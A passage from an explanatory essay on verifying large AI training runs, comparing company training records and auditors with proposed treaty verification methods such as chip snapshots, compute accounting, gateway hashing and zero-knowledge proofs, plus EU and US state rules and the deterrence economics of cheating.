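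| The data centre | The number of chips, new cabling, power use, which machines are switched on | What the programs compute and why anyone started them |
| A remote connection | Logs, checkpoints and job lists at any hour, with a larger team | Anything that the company's software does not report; conversations |

An auditor who is in the office for 40 hours a week is there for only 24 per cent of the run, and the staff know which hours those are. A remote program can check the cluster's job list at random moments, at any hour. Suppose the trainer of the invented run used the cluster for an unrecorded ten-hour job. Ten random checks during the eight weeks would catch it only about 7 per cent of the time, while 100 would catch it about half the time. Making 100 checks takes a program very little computing, but no visitor could manage that many.

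However, the remote program has to rely on the job list. A trainer who controls the cluster's software can leave a job off the list or answer an auditor's questions with a different model from the one in training. Someone in the data centre could see that 10,000 chips are drawing power while the list accounts for 4,096, but she would then need the office to explain what the rest are doing.

People who share an office for months also tend to become friends, and an auditor may hesitate to embarrass colleagues who have been helpful. A remote team avoids some of that but misses the casual remarks that help an auditor notice what she is overlooking. An audit can combine the two approaches by having remote software sample the run continuously and sending people to the office or data centre at short notice when the samples and the record disagree. The agreement must then allow unannounced visits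 by auditors the company has approved in advance, since screening a new auditor would alert the company to the visit.

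## How proposed international agreements would verify training

An auditor inside a company can usually rely on outsiders, such as the chip maker or data-centre operator, and on employees who are free to resign and talk. A government that has decided to break an agreement secretly can order all of them to tell the same false story. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which depend on trusting at least one of these parties. Several of the computer-security experts they interviewed said that such an opponent differs from the ones they normally plan for. The study is a working paper from the research institute RAND and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

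The inspected state also has reason to distrust the inspectors, who could use their access to steal the weights or sabotage the machines. A rival must therefore be able to check a training run without seeing most of it.

Without such checks, neither side has much reason to hold back. In 2025, when an interviewer asked US vice-president JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes this answer to show that governments may see restraint as a national security risk. Rivals have overcome this problem before. Shavit notes that Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties, in exchange for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits.

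### Snapshots from a sample of chips

Most later proposals draw on a scheme Shavit published in 2023. A large network doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. Software built into each chip briefly pauses it at random times, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example. The software copies the chip's piece of the weights to storage that the trainer controls, and keeps a hash of that piece where the trainer can't alter it.

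An inspector later reads the hash from the chip. The trainer then has to produce the matching piece of the weights and a training transcript that leads to it. The two sides test the transcript together in a neutral computing cluster, so the trainer doesn't have to hand over its data or weights. In the cluster Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier would supply and guard the computers in an inner room, while the trainer would guard the outer room and control what leaves. The rooms may need metal shielding to block radio signals.

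Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so the scheme relies on physical inspection. Inspectors visit the data centre, or the trainer removes the storage from a server and sends the rest to a neutral site. The inspectors check the chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.

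They need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a treaty limits each run to 3.15 × 10²⁴ operations, half the computation of the invented run, and a state with 100,000 chips secretly carries out the whole run. Snapshots from the first half prove nothing, since the trainer could have stopped there. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, the second half occupies about 1,200 chips for 30 days. In that time, 95 per cent of them record at least one snapshot. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds incriminating evidence with probability

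0.012 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0115

and a monthly inspection of 200 chips finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0115)²⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Real chips run well below their theoretical maximum, so the state would need more of them, or more time, and would leave more evidence.

A government could also spread one run over the chips of several companies, so inspectors would have to sample all the companies' chips together. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year. That would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

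The built-in software has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and their location varies from program to program. It also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all.

### Four claims to verify

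Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts, each corresponding to a way the trainer in the invented run could break a rule while keeping the record intact.

| What the verifier has to establish | Violation it should catch |
|---|---|
| Declared work is what the trainer says it is | The manifest lists a licensed corpus, but the machines read a pirated one |
| Declared work follows the rules | The manifest openly lists forbidden texts, and the trainer hopes nobody will notice |
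| Known data centres did no other large job | The record covers 4,096 chips, while the other 5,904 train a second model |
| No large data centre is hidden | The second model is trained at a site the verifier has never heard of |

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If three checks would each catch a violation 99 per cent of the time but the search for hidden sites would catch one only 40 per cent of the time, the state will build a hidden site, and the regime is only 40 per cent effective. The state could also split a large violation into smaller ones that each stay below a threshold.

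The framework covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and colleagues say a verifier could confirm that 90 per cent of a large model's training data meets some standard, but not necessarily that all of it does, because even a small job could break the stricter rule.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Each is meant to cover all four claims, so that if one layer fails, the remaining layers still cover them.

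| Layer | What it could show | Main unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data produced which weights | Poor security record; possibly hostile suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | What the chips sent one another | Nobody can yet confirm a whole job from its traffic; tapping single chips requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How much work the chips did, for comparison with the declarations | Wide margins of error; verifiers need other evidence that the declared work is real |
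| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about and report | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepted messages or computer intrusions reveal | Uncertain results that other countries can't easily check |

The chip layer relies on *secure boot*, which prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. The approved software can then sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced the result. Because a trainer might delete a certificate it wants to hide, the chip could also count certificates with a counter that only goes up. A count of 412 would show that one certificate is missing if the trainer presents only 411.

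This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but its value depends entirely on the chip's security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. An Intel report lists 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. A flaw in the hardware itself may be fixable only by replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

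Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that both states could design and examine together. A *network tap* copies data as it passes between machines. Two servers might exchange about 100 GB every second, enough to fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. The verifier would have to show from these samples that the cluster ran the declared job and nothing else, and nobody has yet worked out how. If the machines encrypt their traffic, the verifier also needs a secure way to use the keys.

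### What employees and spies can add

Large training projects involve many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254. A government may watch its engineers' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier secure a building near the laboratory for employees to report violations in person. All relevant employees would visit regularly and stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had something to report.

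The trainer would load its declarations onto a computer, and during a visit an engineer could read the ones about her own work. Representatives of both sides would stay in the room but would not see the screen. The verifier would take away only a hash of the files, to confirm that the trainer had made the same declarations elsewhere. If the data manifest named a corpus she had never loaded, the engineer could say so without handing over any code or data. She might still stay silent if her government could guess who had spoken. The proposed incentives for speaking include money and asylum.

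People may reveal a violation in interviews without meaning to. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to agreed subjects. Better lie detectors would help, but the researchers advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

A government can guard against both methods by limiting the secret to a small group and watching its members closely. This gets easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a third country has to decide whether to believe an agency that may have its own reasons for making an accusation.

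These layers need little new technology, so states could start using them soonest. They also protect the technical layers, because a state that tampers with chips or meters needs people to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

The verifier could search for hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and asking to see a random selection. If a state had diverted 4,096 chips from a stock of 4 million, about 0.1 per cent, a random check of 3,200 chips would include at least one of the missing ones about 96 per cent of the time. This works only if the verifier knows about all 4 million, which is much harder for chips sold before the agreement. Satellite images can help, but a state could build underground or even under water. Few companies know how to build under water, though, so a state that tried it would create new potential whistleblowers.

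### Compute accounting on the invented run

Inspectors at a known data centre can count the chips and use power meters to see when they are running. In *compute accounting*, the verifier compares those chip-hours with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that it achieves in practice. The Apertus speed assumed so far for the invented run is about 32 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a better-tuned cluster might reach 40 per cent, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run's 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations would then take about 182,000 chip-days, or about 18 days on 10,000 chips.

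Suppose the trainer reaches 40 per cent but convinces the verifier that 35 per cent is the best possible. At 35 per cent, the run would take about 208,000 chip-days, or nearly 21 days on the same 10,000 chips. The trainer finishes after 18 days and can use the cluster for other work during the remaining two and a half. That is enough time for another 9 × 10²³ operations, an eighth of the total for the 21 days. By Shavit's figures, that is more than it took to train Chinchilla, a well-known language model from 2022.

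The same error has worse consequences for a state with more chips. If 100,000 chips ran all year, an eighth of their work would be enough for about 25 secret runs the size of the invented one.

The verifier can guard against this by assuming high utilisation, but then honest trainers come under suspicion. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and an honest trainer achieves only 35 per cent, an eighth of the trainer's chip-hours are unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a trainer improve its software, perhaps with payment for the money saved. This would teach a rival to train faster, although the possible gain is limited.

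An honest trainer also has to declare training work that it discarded. An abandoned branch of 300 billion tokens, like the one in the first Apertus run, would account for 2 per cent of the hypothetical run's chip-hours. If the trainer didn't declare the branch, the verifier might mistake those chip-hours for a hidden job. The verifier should therefore respond to a first discrepancy with questions, and only later with closer inspections or a demand to stop the machines.

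Power meters can narrow the range of plausible utilisation because a chip uses more electricity when it works harder, but the energy per operation also depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, the time of day changed the speed by 1 to 2 per cent. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a verifier who estimates operations from power use gets a higher total than one who calculates the total from parameters and tokens.

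A verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. The verifier could measure the expected pattern on similar machines, but would need to be sure that a secret job could not produce the same pattern.

Compute accounting assumes that the declared operations took place. A trainer could invent jobs, or declare the same one twice, to explain the time spent on a secret run. Baker and colleagues would expose invented jobs by replaying random parts of the declared work. A job declared twice would pass a replay, so the verifier also has to look for identical or nearly identical declarations and require that they be rare. Compute accounting in turn supports replay, because a trainer whose chip-hours are nearly all accounted for has little computing power left to fabricate a convincing transcript.

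### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing the checks at the boundary of the data centre, where there are far fewer cables to watch than between the chips. A gateway device would hash all data passing between the data centre and the outside world. The verifier would receive only the hashes and record when they arrived. The trainer would keep the data for as long as the agreement required.

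The verifier could later choose any hash and demand the data behind it. The trainer would send the data to a separate, secure facility, which would repeat the declared computation and check whether it produced the same output.

If a trainer misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, by the same calculation as in the search for diverted chips. The number of challenges needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the amount of traffic, so it is the same for a small cluster as for one with 100,000 chips. If only one record in a million were false, the same confidence would take about 3.2 million challenges.

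Each state would supply the parts it relies on, so the two would not have to trust the same processor. Simple optical splitters would copy the light in the cables so that each state could monitor the other's parts. The trainer could use this to confirm that only hashes reached the verifier. When the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to a number before either revealed its own, and the device would combine the two.

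The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre. It would not stop the work itself, which Cankaya and colleagues say other measures, such as accounting for the chips' use, have to address. The design focuses on models answering customers' requests. For a training run, it could establish which data entered the building and which weights left it, but it would reveal little about what happened in between.

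The gateway is useful only if no other connection exists, so someone also has to monitor the building. Cankaya and colleagues concede that no design can block all hidden information, and they aim to make large transfers impractical. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. As of their 2026 paper, nobody had built or tested one.

### A proof that hides the weights

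A *zero-knowledge proof* proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data used in it. This would suit rival states very well, but existing methods are far too slow for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cited an estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Their design avoids most of this cost by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of the run.

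1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the data set, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer of the network at every step. A network tap hashes the messages between servers, so that the trainer is not the only source of evidence.
3. The verifier picks a step and some of its intermediate results. The trainer repeats the step on its own chips.
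4. A proof program checks that the repeated values match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct. The verifier receives only the proof.

The program checks 4,605 randomly chosen values from each large multiplication. If at least 1 per cent of the values are wrong, the chance of missing every error is at most about one in 10²⁰. If one value in a million is wrong, the chance of finding an error is only about half a per cent.

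The design could also enforce a limit on computation. Each step of the hypothetical run takes 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and every proof would add its step's operations to a running total. With a limit of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the trainer could not produce a valid proof for step 1,000,001. This limit applies only to one declared run, so a second run on other chips would still have to be detected through the compute accounting.

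Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase comes from making the arithmetic repeatable bit for bit, an overhead that has been measured only on a much smaller model. They think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems.

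The riskiest of these problems, and one central to the design, is producing a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation*, the calculation that works out how each weight should change during training. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has done this for a complete language model in the number formats that chips use, even one with a million parameters. The invented run's model has 70,000 times as many. The researchers acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the whole protocol.

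Hardware errors also make verification difficult. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. In the invented run's 5.6 million chip-hours, this would happen about 56 to 560 times. Nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes disguised as errors.

The design also covers only the pretraining of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, models that use only some of their weights at a time, runs spread over several data centres, or the traffic between chips in the same server. Training at large laboratories involves all of these, so the 36-month estimate is for much simpler training than theirs.

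### If replay is impossible

Nearly all the technical proposals require somebody to repeat part of the computation. That may be impossible if the trainer has deleted the data, if the chips don't give repeatable results, or if the model learned from a live website that has since changed.

| Method | What somebody has to repeat | What remains without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots | Parts of the transcript, to test whether it leads to the logged weights | Evidence that certain chips held certain weights, for comparison with declared checkpoints |
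| Signed chip certificates | Nothing, in principle | The full certificate, if the chip is secure |
| Network taps | A sample of the small programs that the chips ran | The amount and pattern of the traffic |
| Compute accounting | Random parts of the declared work | The number of chip-hours, and an upper limit on the computation |
| Gateway device | The work behind the challenged hashes | A fixed record of what entered and left |
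| Zero-knowledge proofs | Each challenged step, on the trainer's own chips | Hashes made during the run |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Nothing | All of their evidence |

Without replay, a verifier can still learn a good deal about the amount of computation, but much less about its content. In 18 days, 10,000 chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second can't perform more than about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever their owner declares. This limit is loose, at two and a half times the computation in the invented run, but it doesn't depend on a transcript. To learn which texts the chips processed, the verifier would have to rely on secure chips, people, or memorisation tests if the checkpoints still exist.

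States could choose rules that need less replay. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider using network equipment to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. Running a model to answer questions requires much less communication between chips than a large training run, so a suitable limit would make large training runs impractically slow while still allowing models to answer questions. Inspectors would have to check the equipment but would not need to know what data the chips were processing.

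Harack and colleagues (2025) propose keeping more of the detail. Their "digital perimeters" commit to a cluster's traffic so that a verifier can ask about it later, and the gateway device builds on this idea. Baker and colleagues also cite them on human auditors who would volunteer to be physically isolated so that they could study sensitive material without leaking it.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict the scale of training and track the chips used for it. A verifier could show that a state had broken the agreement by finding an undeclared run above the threshold, without needing the run's data manifest or a replay. However, the verifier would need a nearly complete count of the world's advanced chips, which becomes harder to get as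 governments sell or lose track of more chips before they sign.

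## Company records and treaty verification compared

Keeping a company's training record and verifying a treaty between rival states would use many of the same methods, including hashes, sampled replay and staff interviews. They differ mainly in the kind of cheat they have to catch. A company record works best against Shavit's covert adversary, which has to appear compliant. Treaty verification has to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues assume this kind of opponent, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

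| Point | Company record with auditors | Treaty regime |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed opponent | A firm that lies only if it expects to get away with it | A state that can order staff and suppliers to support the lie |
| What is counted | One declared run, with its branches | All large-scale computing, declared or not |
| Who controls the measuring equipment | The trainer, apart from the cosigners' machines and whatever an auditor keeps | Both sides, through devices that each has examined |
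| What outsiders see | Hashes for the public; selected data, checkpoints and staff for auditors | Chip counts and hashes; weights and data only inside a secure cluster |
| Cost | Little for hashing; about $1.1 million to replay a tenth of the invented run, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | Inspectors, neutral clusters and new devices; up to $120 billion if 4 million insecure chips need replacing |
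| Readiness in late 2026 | Working tools, first embedded auditors, no known public log of a large run | Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon; most of the devices need years of research |
| What follows from a false entry | A fine, a lawsuit or lost customers | An accusation, sanctions or the end of the agreement |

Checking company records takes more work as the number of declared runs grows, while a treaty verifier has to account for every large group of chips, including those whose owner says they were idle. This explains much of the difference in cost between the two.

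A company's auditor may well see more than a treaty inspector. The company can let her read transcripts and question researchers because a court would enforce the confidentiality agreement she signed. A government has no such remedy if a foreign inspector takes its secrets home. Treaty designs therefore need equipment that gives inspectors the results of checks without revealing the underlying data, and most of it does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. A government that refuses such access will have to wait longer for an agreement that its rival can verify.

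### What domestic law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring a training record. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It must describe the training process, where the data came from and how the provider selected it, how many operations training used and how long it took. The EU's AI Office can demand to see this documentation. The provider must also publish a summary of the training data, but the summary need not name individual books, so it would help the novelist very little.

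The trainer writes all of this itself. For the invented run, it might state that the 15 trillion tokens came from licensed and public sources. Hashes of the batches or checkpoints would let anyone test that statement later, but the Act does not require them.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its transparency chapter promise to keep the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market and to protect it from unintended alteration. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring tamper evidence, but it only protects the file against accidents and intruders, and the company that trained the model could still alter it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

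The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or giving the Commission misleading information. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this power. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market and fine it for refusing.

American state laws have fewer requirements about training and apply to fewer models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules in Illinois, California and New York, gives a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for all three. The invented run uses a sixteenth of that, and on its 4,096 chips it would have to continue for about two and a half years before any of these laws applied. The EU's documentation duty would cover it, because the Commission's guidelines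 set the threshold for a general-purpose model at about 10²³ operations.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, covering its uses and their assessments of catastrophic risk. These documents are not records of training, and the only material developers must keep, for five years, is what they cut from the published versions. An older California law also relies on developers' own accounts, requiring those that make generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

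In October 2026, California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes them as creating a process for validating AI auditors and mentions no duty on developers to keep training records.

The New York State Senate's first version of the state's AI safety law required developers to keep their full safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The protocol was a plan for managing risk, so this rule did not cover the training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* later replaced the article containing this rule. The current law takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' comparison of the law lists a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and registration, but no independent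 audit or training record.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's requirements, chiefly those concerning the company's safety framework, and would have little reason to examine the training data unless the framework made promises about it.

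The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove copies. Applied strictly, this rule would stop her from leaving with even a 32-byte hash of what she had seen. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the law preserves the auditor's conclusions for longer than the evidence behind them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee both. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord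 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This monitoring would produce logs, but the companies didn't promise to keep them or protect them from later changes.

The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe one testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can choose who examines it and what the examination covers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that under the first deadlines, agreed on 3 December, the companies are to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. A rule on training records would naturally belong in those standards.

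According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would require an annual independent audit of large developers. The largest, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. An organisation present all year could watch a training run as it happens, while an annual auditor would usually miss it.

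| Rule | Does it require a record of training? | What the developer must keep | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, a description of the process, data and computation | Up-to-date documentation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, the same on a standard form | Documentation for ten years | The Act's fines |
| California SB 53 | No | Passages cut from published documents, for five years | $1 million |
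| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None that Crowell & Moring mention | None that Crowell & Moring mention | None that Crowell & Moring mention |
| New York RAISE Act | None in Latham & Watkins' comparison | None in the comparison | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Audit report for the model's time in use plus five years; cut passages for five years | $1 million, then $3 million |
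| White House accord | No | Nothing specified | None |

As far as their wording and the law firms' summaries show, none of these rules requires tamper-evident records. But a large developer could bind itself to keep them, because California and Illinois both require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a framework promised a hash-chained record of every large run, breaking the chain would breach the law, and in Illinois the annual auditor would have to check the chain. The developer could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

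### What happens to a liar

A false entry in a training log is not automatically illegal in the United States. California and Illinois forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and lies by large developers about how they follow their frameworks. Suppose the invented trainer's log lists a licensed corpus, but the trainer used a pirated one. That lie concerns copyright, so neither ban would clearly apply. A ban would be much easier to apply if the log falsely stated that the trainer had removed texts about making nerve gas, as its framework promised. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

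When one state accuses another of breaking a treaty, no court is certain to hear the case. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party seriously breaches it. The injured state can also stop chip exports or resume its own training. These steps can take years, while the invented training run takes eight weeks. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile in 2014 and left the treaty that banned it in 2019. After the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, the UN Security Council took 15 months to impose sanctions.

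A treaty can make accusations easier to prove by making obstruction a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, and that states could presume the refusing party was hiding something, as they do with nuclear materials. Domestic regulators could apply the same idea to training records. A company would then face a penalty for failing to produce the checkpoints behind a committed hash, even if nobody could prove what the missing files contained.

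### When a weak check is enough

A would-be cheat compares what it can gain with what it expects to lose. In the simplest case, cheating pays if

G > p × a × L

where G is the gain, p the probability of detection, a the probability that somebody acts on the discovery and L the loss that follows.

Suppose a firm with an annual turnover of $20 billion saves $30 million by training one segment of the invented run on pirated books. A verifier replays 100 of the 1,000 segments, so it has a 10 per cent chance of detecting this. Suppose also a state values a secret lead in AI at $100 billion, and would lose $125 billion through sanctions and its rival's response if anyone exposed it. These sums are invented, except for the legal maximums, and the table assumes that discovery always leads to action.

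| | Firm facing a $1 million state fine | Firm facing the highest EU fine | State under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $30 million | $30 million | $100 billion |
| Loss if caught | $1 million | $600 million | $125 billion |
| Expected loss at 10% detection | $100,000 | $60 million | $12.5 billion |
| Detection rate at which cheating stops paying | None | 5% | 80% |

The same check deters the firm under EU rules but does not deter the state. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the firm even if detection were certain, so better cryptography would be of little use without a higher penalty. Deterrence under EU rules is also weaker than the maximum fine suggests, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the firm expected to pay a tenth of it, $60 million, the verifier would need a 50 per cent chance of catching the lie to deter it.

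Other losses can be larger than the fine. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a suit over pirated copies. One segment of the invented run holds 15 billion tokens, or roughly 125,000 novels, so at the same price per book the firm would owe $375 million. A 10 per cent chance of owing that much is an expected loss of $37.5 million, which exceeds the gain even without an EU fine. A public hash of the false manifest would weaken the firm's position in court, because the firm couldn't later claim to have listed the pirated books.

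Treaties need much higher detection rates, and Baker and colleagues' stack of separate layers is one way to reach them. If six independent layers each had a 25 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would do so with probability

1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82%

That is just enough to deter the state in the example. If the state defeated two of the layers, the figure would fall to 68 per cent and cheating would be worth the risk again. The layers might also fail together, since a small and loyal team could weaken all three of the layers that rely on people.

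The factor a matters most for states, because a partner that ends a treaty also loses the treaty's protection. If the state expected its partner to act on only half of the violations it discovered, the state's expected loss would be $62.5 billion even if detection were certain, and no amount of inspection would deter it. Late discovery also weakens deterrence, because a government that has finished a secret run keeps the weights, whereas a regulator can press a firm to withdraw a model. A treaty verifier therefore needs to find the run before it finishes.

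A manager who expects to collect a bonus and leave before anyone checks the log may accept a risk that would be foolish for the company. A government may cheat on a treaty even when it expects to lose more than it gains, because it fears that its rival is already cheating.

### Five violations

The next table compares a published, cosigned record with no further checks, the same record with auditors who can replay segments and question staff, and a treaty regime whose proposed layers work.

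| Violation | Record alone | Record with auditors | Treaty regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated entry | Caught, if outsiders hold the earlier tree heads | Caught; auditors can also compare their own dated copies | Caught, if the verifier receives and dates the hashes itself |
| Undeclared data | Missed | Large amounts probably caught by replay; a few documents usually missed | Much the same, with replay in a neutral cluster |
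| Secret second run | Missed | Caught if it used a cluster the auditors can see, or if somebody talks | Probably caught at known sites if it is large; a small run could fit within the margin of error |
| Understated computation | Caught only if entries contradict each other | Probably caught by comparing replayed steps with chip-hours | Probably caught by chip counts and power meters |
| Hidden data centre | Missed | Missed, unless an employee reports it | Perhaps caught by chip tracking, informants or intelligence |

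A cosigned log deals with backdating almost by itself, and a treaty adds little except a check on the cosigners. A company's auditor may be better than a treaty inspector at detecting undeclared data. The auditor can search the data team's messages and ask why a folder disappeared, whereas the inspector may have only a replay of the training run whose final weights differ slightly too much from the saved ones.

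Treaty verification is better at detecting the second run and the hidden site, because finding them requires knowledge of hardware that no training record mentions. These are also the cases where it is least certain to work, because the search depends on a nearly complete list of chips. Understated computation is an intermediate case. A trainer that declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion could write a consistent record of the smaller run, but about 3.7 million of its 5.6 million chip-hours would be unexplained. Anyone with a reliable count of chip-hours, whether a company auditor or a foreign government, would notice the gap.

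### Company records as a first stage

Companies could test much of what a treaty needs before any government signs one. Baker and colleagues list voluntary corporate commitments and deliberate attempts to break the proposed systems as possible pilot programmes. Scher and Thiergart observe that many of the methods work for both domestic and international rules, and that early work could matter even if a country needs only domestic rules.

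One benefit would be a shared format. If every developer defined a segment, a branch and a restart in the same way, a treaty verifier could read all their declarations with one program, and negotiators wouldn't have to settle those definitions while also arguing about limits. Companies would also have a commercial reason to help. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might relax chip export bans on whole countries if they could verify how buyers use the chips, which would let chip makers sell more.

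Years of ordinary records would also show what honest training looks like. Nobody yet knows how far replays drift on clusters of many thousands of chips, or how much utilisation varies between well-run sites, and a treaty verifier would need both figures to set its tolerances. Records from before an agreement can also help verifiers. When South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors checked its declared stock of enriched uranium partly against years of operating records from its enrichment plant.

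Verification needs trained people as well as equipment. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors under the Illinois rules at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience of formal audits. Auditors who had spent several years replaying segments of training runs and questioning staff would be obvious recruits for an international inspectorate, although a rival state might reject anyone who had worked closely with the other side's companies.

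The main argument against starting with company records is that they could create false confidence. A company's records can pass every audit for five years because the company had no reason to cheat, or because the penalty was large enough for a 10 per cent check to deter it. That success is weak evidence that the same checks would work on a government with $100 billion at stake. A minister told that all the country's large models have verified records may also not realise that the verification never covered unrecorded runs.

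A more practical objection concerns unrecorded hardware. Even a perfect record of every declared run would not help a treaty verifier determine how many chips exist. Scher and Thiergart include chip tracking among the measures that have to start early. Company records could therefore make treaty verification harder if governments treated them as sufficient progress and put off a chip register.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power, and partly for that reason they limit it to large-scale computing. The same limit seems sensible for a domestic register, which a government could otherwise use to watch small companies and university laboratories.

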